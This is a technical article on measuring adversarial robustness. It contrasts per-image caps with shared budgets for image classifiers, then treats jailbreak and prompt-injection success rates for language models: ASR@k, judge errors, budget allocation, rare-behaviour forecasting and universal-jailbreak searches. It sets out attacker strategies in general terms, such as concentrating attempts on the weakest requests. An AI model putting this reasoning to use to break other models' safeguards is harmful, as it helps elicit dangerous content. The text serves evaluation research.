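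The waste comes from images that the classifier already gets wrong. Cross-entropy keeps rising as a wrong answer becomes more confident, and it is usually most sensitive on those images. It is nearly flat on images that the classifier confidently gets right. An attack that gives more of its budget to images where the loss is more sensitive therefore uses much of it on errors it has already caused. This does no harm under a per-input cap, because budget saved on one image can't be used on another.

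Bai and colleagues fixed the problem with ReDLR, a "rectified" version of DLR that is zero for every image the classifier gets wrong, so perturbing a misclassified image further does not increase the loss. With ReDLR, mean accuracy was 12 points lower than under the per-image cap on the first measure and 14 points lower on the second.

In theory, accuracy had to fall under the shared budget, but the size of the fall varied widely between networks. Two of the strongest had almost the same accuracy under the cap at 8/255, 66.58% and 66.11%, but scored 47.97% and 59.34% under the shared budget. Other networks switched order. For example, the network listed as Chen2020Adversarial led Andriushchenko2020Understanding by 51.56% to 43.93% under the cap, but trailed it by 29.66% to 37.86% under the shared budget.

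However, these figures are only upper bounds on the true accuracies. A network might seem to do well under the shared budget because its break distances are large or because this attack works poorly on it.

### Stronger attacks and much lower scores

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage attack that follows the knapsack solution more closely. The first stage searches for a nearby altered version of each image that the classifier gets wrong, then estimates the break distance by repeatedly halving the gap between the last version classified correctly and the first classified incorrectly. The second stage uses linear programming to decide which images to break, and counts errors directly instead of relying on a loss.

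Their tests covered 18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The radius was 8/255 for the first two and 4/255 for ImageNet, measured by the largest pixel change. The table gives mean accuracies, with the 2023 attack on the same networks for comparison:

| Images | Networks | 2023 attack, order 2 | New attack, order 2 | New attack, order 1 |
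|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 45.6% | 29.5% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 23.2% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 35.1% | 17.7% | 8.8% |

The earlier results had therefore understated the effect of the threat model's shape. A small ResNet-18 classified 84.59% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 55.54% under the cap. The 2023 attack reduced its accuracy to 46.71% at order 2, which suggested that sharing the budget across images lowered accuracy by about 9 points. The new attack reduced it to 25.19%, so the drop was at least 30 points. At order 1, the network's accuracy was 12.89%.

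An attack that is strong under one shape may be mediocre under the other. The new search gave the lowest accuracy on all 18 networks at order 2, but under the cap, AutoAttack did better on all three networks where Le and colleagues ran it. The likely reason is that a capped attacker only needs an error somewhere within the limit, whereas an attacker with a shared budget saves some of that budget every time it finds an error closer to the original image. Their tests of the halving step support this explanation. Adding it to four older attacks lowered mean accuracy by 3 to 20 points at orders 1 and 2. Under the cap, it made almost no difference to three and lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points for the fourth. An evaluator who takes a standard capped attack and changes only the budget rule will probably overestimate robustness.

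The new attack also confirms that rankings can change on real networks. One CIFAR-10 network scored 65.84% under the cap, almost 6 points below another at 71.72%. (Each figure is the lowest that any of five attacks found.) But the first network was slightly ahead at order 2, by 40.76% to 39.47%, and at order 1, by 27.69% to 25.74%.

A shared budget lets an attacker concentrate its changes on a few images and alter what they show, which the cap on each image was meant to prevent. The low scores here don't depend on such changes, because the search takes at most 16 steps of a quarter of the radius each and so never moves an image by more than four times the radius. For CIFAR-10 that is 32/255, or about an eighth of the brightness range, which is half of what Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy allowed on handwritten digits. With this limit, the test in effect used a budget set instead of a pure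 shared budget.

### When loss and error disagree

Errors are hard to optimize directly, so developers and evaluators often use cross-entropy instead. This can give the wrong ranking even if they compute the worst case exactly.

Suppose there are two classes. Model C gives the right answer under every allowed attack, but only with 51% confidence. Its cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer, is always 0.67. Model D is almost certain of the right answer on unaltered images, so its loss there is close to zero. But an attacker can alter 90% of the images so that Model D gives the right answer a probability of 49%, for a loss of 0.71. Its worst-case average loss is 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.64. Model D is therefore better by cross-entropy, even though an attacker can make it misclassify 90% of the images and Model C none.

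Le and colleagues proved that such cases exist at every positive radius and every order, including the per-input cap. For cross-entropy, DLR and several other common losses, a classifier with a worst-case error arbitrarily close to 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than a classifier with no errors. They also found that the only losses that always rank classifiers correctly are those equal to the error count multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant that may differ between labels. This excludes any loss that varies with the confidence of a correct answer.

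The theorem shows that misordering is possible, not that it is common. To look for it in practice, they compared the ResNet-18 with eight other trained networks on CIFAR-10. One of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy loss than the ResNet-18 at every order they tried. They then produced more extreme disagreements, with one network always wrong and the other always right, but did so by choosing single images for the purpose.

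For an evaluator the remedy is simple. Loss can guide the search for damaging changes, but the reported score should count errors.

### Training against a shared budget

Developers can also train a network to withstand a shared budget. Staib and Jegelka tried this on handwritten digits by keeping a separate allowance for each training image and letting the attacker move effort between images. All allowances started at 0.1. As Staib and Jegelka raised the order from 2 to 7, the allowances settled closer to 0.1, as the theory predicts. But the resulting networks were no better against capped attacks, and ordinary training against a strong capped attack gave the lowest test error. They suggested that their method might not have found the best solution, or that the network might have given up some protection against capped attacks to withstand the stronger attacker. They didn't test the networks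 against an attacker with a shared budget.

In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) trained five RobustBench networks that already did well under the cap for up to 20 more passes each through the original CIFAR-10 images. Their method extends TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for giving different answers to an image and its altered version. They replaced the capped attacker in TRADES with one that has a shared budget at order 2.

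A shared budget makes training harder because networks learn from small batches, here of 512 images, while how much of the budget an attacker should use on one batch depends on the rest of the training set. The researchers estimated the average sensitivity of the whole set from a random tenth of it, and gave each batch a budget in proportion to its own sensitivity. The attack and the learning step also needed different losses. ReDLR suits the attack because it ignores images the network already misclassifies, but the network most needs to learn from those images, so the learning step used cross-entropy.

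With the best settings they tried, accuracy at a radius of 8/255 changed as follows:

| Images used in the original training | Per-input cap | Shared budget, order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| CIFAR-10 only | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| With extra photographs | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| With 20 million synthetic images | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
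| With 20 million synthetic images | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

All five networks improved under the shared budget, by about 1 to 10 points. Under the cap, the two trained only on CIFAR-10 improved and the other three got worse. The researchers attribute those losses to the extra training, which used far fewer images than the networks' original training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1 to 3.6 points for all five.

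It is less clear how much real protection the networks gained. The attack used to measure the improvement was the same kind they had trained against, and Le and colleagues later showed that it misses many errors. They tested the original versions of the two networks in the table's last rows and found accuracies of about 35% at order 2, compared with 53% and 52% under the older attack. They didn't test the retrained versions, so part of the gain could be resistance to one attack method rather than to shared budgets in general.

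## A fixed number of attempts at each request

ASR@k is the share of requests that a language model fulfills at least once when the attacker gets k attempts at each. It is the counterpart of a test that sets a cap for each image. If k is 100 and the attacker succeeds on the third attempt at one request, they can't use the remaining 97 on a harder request.

Chance affects results more with language models than with image classifiers. A classifier normally gives the same answer for the same image, so a given change either reaches the break distance or falls short. A language model's words are usually generated partly at random, so the same request may fail 99 times and succeed on the hundredth. The counterpart of the break distance is therefore the number of attempts until the first success, which varies between runs of a test.

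### From one request to a whole test set

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts in a row fail with probability (1 − p) to the power k. So

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts})=1-(1-p)^k$$

If p is 1%, the chance of success is 60% within 90 attempts and 98% within 392. The first success takes 100 attempts on average, but there is still a 37% chance that 100 attempts all fail.

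Requests differ in difficulty, so each has its own p. The expected result for a test set of n requests is the average

$$\text{ASR@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

It is tempting to take a shortcut and put the average p into the formula for one request. For more than one attempt, this is right only if all requests are equally difficult. Otherwise the answer is too high, because a little extra success probability matters a great deal for a request that almost never succeeds and hardly at all for one that would succeed anyway. With two attempts, the correction is exactly the variance of p:

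$$\text{ASR@}2=2\mu-\mu^2-\sigma^2$$

where μ is the mean of p and σ² its variance. ASR@3 also depends on the average of p cubed, and each further attempt brings in another power. The more attempts a test allows, the more its result depends on the whole distribution of difficulty.

Three models could each have an ASR@1 of 1% and behave very differently after that:

| Where the 1% comes from | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
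|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| A tenth of requests succeed 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| One request in a hundred always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Real defences differ in the same way. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured two in *Depth, Not Breadth*. The first stopped 99.8% of single attempts but failed on 12 of 100 harmful requests within 100 attempts each. The second stopped only 95.6% of single attempts but failed on 10 of the 100. If all requests had been equally difficult, the defences would have failed on about 18 and 99 requests, so the second defence's failures must have been concentrated on a few requests.

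### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use the statistical distinction between an estimate and an estimand to explain which success rates are comparable. An estimate is the number a test produces, and the estimand is the quantity it is meant to approximate. In a drug trial, the share of participants who survive for three years is an estimate, and the three-year survival rate among all such patients is the estimand. Nobody would compare three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another, however many patients took part.

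To pin down the estimand in red-teaming, they define a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

- a criterion for which responses count as a success
- a distribution of harmful requests that the attacker might make
- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information

In an actual test, a judge stands in for the criterion and a list of requests stands in for the distribution. The evaluator also needs a rule for combining several responses to the same request. If P is a request drawn from the distribution D, and each response to it independently succeeds with probability p(P), then the estimands for a single response and for the best of k are

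$$A_1=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim D}\left[p(P)\right],\qquad A_k=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim D}\left[1-(1-p(P))^k\right]$$

These are different quantities, and testing more requests won't bring them closer together.

The published comparison of 89% with 31% scored the two methods on different numbers of responses per request. The newer method drew 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings of the target model. The older method produced 500 versions of each request, but the researchers scored only a response to the last one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have taken the best result from 392 of those versions.

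They also reran part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models to find out how much it mattered that they had varied the settings for how randomly the model chose words. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings, but success within 49 tries rose as the output became more random. Extra randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but raised the chance of success for others from practically zero to slightly above zero.

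For example, suppose one request succeeds 60% of the time and ten others never succeed. If the first rate falls to 40% and the other ten rise to 2% each, the average success rate of a single response stays at about 5.5%. But the average chance of at least one success in 49 tries rises from 9% to 66%, because the first request is still almost certain to succeed and each of the others now has a 63% chance.

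Simply repeating a request can succeed about as often as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B and got at least one success within 50 tries for 83% of them. An earlier evaluation of 17 attack methods, also scored on the best of about 50 responses, had reported 88% for the strongest method on the same model and less than 60% for most of the others. The judges in the two experiments weren't identical, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, a new attack method clearly has to beat plain repetition with the same number of tries before anyone can credit the method.

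The 83% is weaker evidence of how dangerous the model is. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of the same 160 requests are harmless, such as a question about using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found only one where complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

### What developers report

Some developers now publish results for several attempt counts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a prompt injection benchmark. Gray Swan, government institutes and several model developers based it on a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the testers chose attacks that worked on many models.

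Three of the models have published figures for both 1 and 15 attempts. The last column gives the result that the single-attempt rate would imply if attempts were independent and all scenarios equally difficult:

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if equal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

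Rounding makes the size of the gap for Opus 5 uncertain. The reported 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which would imply between 2.2% and 3.7% within 15 attempts. The reported 2.0% could be at most 2.05%. So rounding can't explain the whole gap, but the real gap could be as small as 0.2 points or as large as 1.7. Taken at face value, the figures indicate some inequality in difficulty, but not how much. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, especially at such low rates.

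The gap for GPT 5.6 Sol is far too large to come from rounding. An attack success rate of about 14% in 22% of the scenarios and zero in the rest would produce both of its figures, but so would many other patterns, since two numbers can't determine a whole distribution.

The number of attempts also changes how large the difference between the models looks. With one attempt, the success rate against Sol was somewhere between 12 and 21 times the rate against Opus 5, allowing for rounding. With 15 attempts it was 10 times. (Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some.)

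The other 15-attempt results were 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company. Two smaller versions of GPT 5.6, Terra and Luna, had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%.

OpenAI's own tests put the three versions of GPT 5.6 in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average success rates for such injections of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These are rates per attempt, so they don't show how often a persistent attacker would succeed. The two sets of tests used different attacks and environments, so the reversal may have nothing to do with the number of attempts.

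Differences in difficulty between requests are easier to see when each request gets more attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks from Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The reported rate is fairly close to this prediction at ten attempts but 36 percentage points below it at a hundred.

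Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results separately for each kind of system the model operates in. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment failed, even without safeguards. With a graphical interface, safeguards lowered the success rate over 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and the corresponding test for Opus 5 has 14 scenarios. If the earlier test also had 14, all 200 attempts failed in three scenarios without safeguards, although a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time on average.

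The Opus 5 card has the clearest evidence, because it gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios where at least one did. These results are for Opus 5 with extended thinking (extra reasoning before it acts) and no additional safeguards:

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected if equal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
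| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 of 129 |

In the computer-use test, about 15 of the 200 attempts at one scenario succeeded (7.5%), while all 2,600 attempts at the other 13 scenarios failed.

Part of this concentration may come from the attackers rather than the model, because the attacks in these tests aren't independent random draws. For computer use, Gray Swan's automated attacker optimized its attacks directly against the test scenarios, and an attacker that finds an effective attack can keep using it, which concentrates the successes. Anthropic calls the setup "a deliberately permissive threat model", since real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment and risk being detected when they try repeatedly.

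The two ways of counting sometimes give conflicting results on whether a safeguard helps. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on coding with and without probes that look for injected instructions in incoming material. With the probes, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios broken rose from 8 to 11. The rise may be due to chance because the counts are so small, but someone who saw only one measure would not know that the two conflicted.

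### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

An evaluator who has stored M responses to a request, c of them successful, can work out the result for any smaller number of attempts without running the test again. Zhang and colleagues use the exact chance that a random selection of k stored responses includes a success:

$$1-\binom{M-c}{k}\Big/\binom{M}{k}$$

This works only for k up to M. Predicting beyond that requires an assumption about requests that have succeeded rarely or not at all.

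*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* presents a method for this called SABER. It assumes that the success probabilities of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

where α controls how many requests have a success probability close to zero and β does the same for probabilities close to one. A small α means many nearly impossible requests.

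The chance that a request survives k attempts is (1 − p) to the power k. Multiplying the density by this factor gives another Beta curve, with β + k in place of β, so the average is a ratio of two known constants:

$$1-\text{ASR@}k=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The approximation holds for large k and is a power law, so every tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of unbroken requests by 10^α.

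SABER estimates α from the number of successes at each request. Its main version then starts from the measured result at m attempts and extends it:

$$\text{ASR@}k\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}m)\left(\frac{m}{k}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For example, if 30% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 12% should be unbroken after 1,000. (The paper remarks that risk grows rapidly when α is small. Its formulas imply the opposite, because a small α makes the unbroken share shrink slowly.)

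The researchers tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests, using twelve combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict ASR@1000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts.

The simpler method errs by assuming that a request with no successes so far can never succeed. A request that succeeds 0.3% of the time has a 74% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts, but a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6%. The simpler method predicted 77.2%, and SABER predicted 89.4%.

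In three examples, SABER used 200 attempts per request to predict how many an attacker would need for a 95% success rate. Its predictions were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

These predictions apply only to one combination of attack, model and judge, and to requests like those in the test set. They also assume that difficulty follows a Beta distribution.

### When difficulty doesn't follow the curve

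Under a Beta distribution, no request has a success probability of exactly zero, so SABER always predicts that ASR@k will approach 100% as k grows. That would be wrong for a system that blocks some requests every time, because ASR@k would level off below 100%, as it does for the second and third models in the earlier example.

The computer-use results for Opus 5 look more like two groups than a smooth curve, with one scenario at a 7.5% success rate and thirteen with no successes. The thirteen may still be breakable. If the attempts were independent, 2,600 failures would make an average success rate above about 0.12% unlikely, but at a rate just below that, another 200 attempts on each scenario would still break about a fifth of them. Whether the unbroken scenarios are impossible or only very difficult to break matters little at 200 attempts and much more at 10,000.

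*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) challenges the power law. Biroli ran up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 harmful requests against two small Qwen models and measured the exponent at different points on the curve. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000, whereas under a power law it would settle at a fixed value. The share of unbroken requests therefore shrank faster and faster.

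Biroli's explanation is that success probabilities are closer to log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. This leaves fewer nearly impossible requests than any Beta distribution would. A log-normal model fitted to at most 100 attempts predicted the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2 for both Qwen models. SABER's Beta model was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

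SABER's own results are consistent with this criticism. Its predictions of ASR@1000 were too low in nine of the twelve combinations, as one would expect if the real curve keeps steepening.

For the smaller Qwen model, the two approaches were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Their accuracy differed only after the expected share of unbroken requests had fallen below one in a thousand, where doubling that share changes ASR@k by less than 0.1 percentage points. The disagreement therefore matters little to an evaluator who wants to estimate ASR@k, but it matters more to one who wants to know how many attempts it takes to break the most difficult requests.

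A limited test set can also create patterns of its own. Once an attack has broken almost everything, the rest of the curve depends on the single most difficult request. With n requests, the unbroken share is then roughly

$$\frac{(1-p_{\min})^k}{n}$$

where p with the subscript "min" is the success probability of that request. This falls exponentially, which is faster than any power law. Other researchers had reported such a switch at high attempt counts, and Biroli argues that it comes from the size of the test set. When Biroli took random subsets of the requests, the switch came later for larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. An evaluator with a few hundred requests therefore learns little about the rarest kinds of resistance, however many attempts the test allows.

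Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and set the attack strength so that the typical success rate was 1–5%. The results show that a fixed exponent can fail, but they don't show which curve fits today's strongest models.

### How judge errors build up

Every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to mistake a failure for a success. If it wrongly flags a share f of failed responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success at a request is

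$$1-(1-f)^k$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the judge's false positive rate, f, is 1%. With 50 attempts per request, the measured attack success rate would be 39.5% even if the model never produced a harmful response.

More generally, let t be the share of real successes that the judge recognises. The reported success rate per attempt is then

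$$q=tp+f(1-p)$$

and the reported ASR@k for a set of equally difficult requests is 1 − (1 − q) to the power k. Suppose a request succeeds 0.1% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures. The true chance of success within 100 attempts is 9.5%, but the reported rate will be about 66%.

Missed successes usually distort the reported rate less than false positives do, because the judge can still catch a later success on the same request. A judge that misses half of the successes has roughly the same effect as halving the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, the reported rate at 100 attempts drops only from 99% to 92%.

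Small differences in judge accuracy can therefore make equally safe models look very different. Suppose two models never produce harmful text, but a judge wrongly flags 0.2% of responses from one and 1% from the other. At one attempt, the reported rates differ by less than a percentage point. At 100 attempts, they are 18% and 63%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case, in which other researchers found that two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of responding safely for harmful behaviour but rarely made this error with other models.

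Nguyen and colleagues saw judges diverge in an experiment with 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. They used the original wording and ordinary settings. With one response per request, all three of their judging methods reported a success rate of 0%. With 100 responses, the rates were:

| Judging method | Requests with at least one reported success |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching, which flags any response without a listed refusal phrase | 100% |
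| A classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| A Qwen3 model with written scoring instructions | 50% |

An informal check by hand found real successes for about 42% of the requests. So repetition uncovered harmful responses that a single attempt missed, but more than half of the successes reported by keyword matching were false. Some of the flagged responses were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request.

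For a given average error rate, a judge's false successes inflate ASR@k most when its errors are independent. If the judge keeps misreading replies to the same few requests, they inflate ASR@k less, for the same reason that concentrated weaknesses raise it less. An evaluator can't tell which case applies from the judge's overall accuracy and has to check its errors request by request.

The same problem affects research on how success grows with attempts. When people reviewed a sample of responses from Biroli's experiments without knowing the judges' verdicts, they found only 14% of one judge's reported jailbreaks harmful, compared with 79% of the other's. Biroli repeated the analysis with the stricter judge and with only the successes that both judges accepted. The log-normal model still predicted better than the Beta model, but the estimated difficulty of the requests changed, so the shape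 of the curve may be more reliable than its height.

Tests of actions can avoid much of this error. In Anthropic's browser test, a program checks whether an injection succeeded, so the result doesn't depend on how a judge reads text. For harmful text, people can read the flagged responses to each request and stop at the first real success, since one is enough to settle that request. This takes much less work than reviewing every response.

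## Effort moved freely across requests

ASR@k allows up to k attempts on each request. An attacker with $500 or a free week instead has one budget for the whole campaign, and can use most of it on a few requests or even one.

### Three aims for one budget

Suppose a campaign has B attempts to divide among n requests. If the attacker makes k attempts at request i, written with the subscript i, the shared budget requires

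$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}k_i\le B$$

A cap of B/n attempts at each request has the same size but a different shape.

The best way to divide the budget depends on what the attacker wants. One attacker may want to fulfil as many requests as possible, while another needs only a single success. If each attempt at request i succeeds independently with probability p, they want to maximise these two quantities, respectively:

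$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^{k_i}\right]\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^{k_i}$$

The first measure is the expected number of fulfilled requests, and the second is the chance of fulfilling at least one. A model that always refuses 99 of 100 requests and always fulfils the other one looks very safe by the first measure but fails completely by the second.

Other attackers look for a universal jailbreak, one reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. They choose among attacks rather than requests. If s(v) is the share of requests that attack v works on, they need to find any v for which s(v) reaches some threshold. They try a candidate on several requests mainly to estimate s(v).

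### When the attacker knows the weak spots

An attacker who wants many successes and knows every p should always try the easiest request that is still unbroken, because swapping a harder target for an easier one never lowers the expected number of successes. The same reasoning supports the attack on image classifiers that starts with the smallest break distances.

Suppose 10 requests out of 100 succeed on 10% of attempts and the other 90 succeed on 0.1%. With a cap of ten attempts per request, an attacker fulfils 7.4 requests on average. With a shared budget of 1,000 attempts, the attacker fulfils all ten of the easier requests in about 100 attempts, and the remaining 900 attempts add about 0.9 successes, which raises the average to 10.9.

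An attacker who needs only one success should put every attempt into the weakest request. In the example, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of success if they all go to one of the weak requests, but only 21% if they go to requests picked at random.

A known universal jailbreak makes this kind of planning almost unnecessary. If it works on 75% of requests, one attempt at each of 100 requests fulfils about 75 of them. Without it, an attacker who needs 50 attempts per success would need 3,750 attempts to fulfil the same number. Searching for a universal jailbreak would therefore save attempts overall even if the search took 3,600.

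### When the attacker has to find them

The best plan is quite different if the attacker can't tell the requests apart. Each failure is then evidence that the request is difficult. In the example, an untried request has a 1.09% chance of success on the next attempt, but one that has failed ten times has only a 0.47% chance. The attacker should therefore always try the unbroken request with the fewest failures, which spreads the attempts almost evenly.

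This attacker fulfils about 7.6 requests on average with 1,000 attempts, barely more than the 7.4 under the cap. In this example, nearly all the advantage of the shared budget comes from knowing where the weak spots are. An evaluator who gives the attacker a shared budget therefore also has to decide what the attacker knows about each request's difficulty.

Real attackers are usually somewhere in between, because they can learn as they go. An attack that works on one request is more likely to work on the next. Mathematicians call problems like this multi-armed bandits, after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds. Each pull may win money, and it also helps the gambler decide which machine to play next.

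*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies a version of this problem in which the attacker has 30 known attacks and must decide which to try first. Each request gets at most five attempts. The attacker can't move unspent attempts to another request, but it can use what it learns from one request on later ones. The study compares three sources of information: the attacks' past success rates on other requests, a language model's judgement of which attacks suit the request, and feedback from earlier requests in the same test.

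The table shows the share of requests fulfilled within five attempts on GPT-5.2, with and without a filter called LlamaGuard:

| Information used to order the attacks | No added defence | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Past success rates | 77.0% | 19.0% |
| Past rates and a model's judgement | 79.0% | 28.0% |
| Past rates and feedback | 77.6% | 25.4% |
| All three | 79.8% | 34.6% |

Past success rates helped a lot without the filter, where a random order fulfilled only 19% of requests. An attacker with no past rates who learned only from feedback still fulfilled 64% of requests on the undefended model. The filter changed which attacks worked best, so the old ranking became a poor guide and the other two sources mattered more.

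Learning can also hurt the attacker, who has to try attacks that may be worse. On Gemma-4-26B, where the past rates were already a good guide, adding feedback to them lowered success on the first attempt from 59% to 49.8%.

Even with a cap on attempts, the result for one request can therefore depend on which requests came before it. In six test conditions, reordering the requests changed the five-attempt success rate by 2 to 8 percentage points for the method that combined past rates with feedback.

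### Forecasting the weakest query among many

A small test may miss the query most likely to produce a harmful answer. If one query in 10,000 reliably produces a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce a harmful answer. A query here is one particular wording, so many queries can share the same harmful goal.

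Their method relies on the fact that a query can have a measurable chance of producing harmful output even if it has never done so in a test. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability p of the harmful output for every test query, however small it is.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
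4. Extend the line to the rarity that matters, such as one query in 100,000.

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, gives a reason to expect a straight line. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, the line means that

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-d}$$

where C and d come from the fit. Suppose one query in 100 has a success probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, so it should shrink by a third again with each further factor of ten. The forecast is then 0.2% for the top query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top query in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would almost certainly have found nothing.

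Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base models behind them. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest success probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

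The main method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they give a developer false confidence.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the weakest query would succeed more than half the time.

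The highest success probability matters most for an attacker who can find the best wording and repeat it. If many people each try a different wording once, the chance of at least one success depends on all the queries together, and it can be high even if every query is unlikely to succeed. For example, 100,000 queries that each succeed one time in 20,000 have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one success.

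The forecasts assume that later queries resemble the test queries. An attacker who changes their approach in response to the model breaks that assumption.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to allocate a red-teaming budget. The tester could generate many queries with a cheap model, or between 10 and 100 times fewer with a better one. Across 223 settings, choosing by forecast identified the option that found the weaker spot 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that did so more often overall. When the two options' results differed by more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

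### Pricing the search for a universal jailbreak

Some evaluators measure how much effort it takes to find an attack, rather than how often attacks succeed within a fixed number of attempts. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, did this for four leading models in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the test.

The 1,500 candidate attacks were combinations of 67 known jailbreaking techniques. A computer chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

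Running every candidate on every request would have taken too many resources, so the team screened candidates in stages. A candidate first had to work on four of eight requests in a domain, and then on half of another 24. Only candidates that passed both stages went on to all 72 requests.

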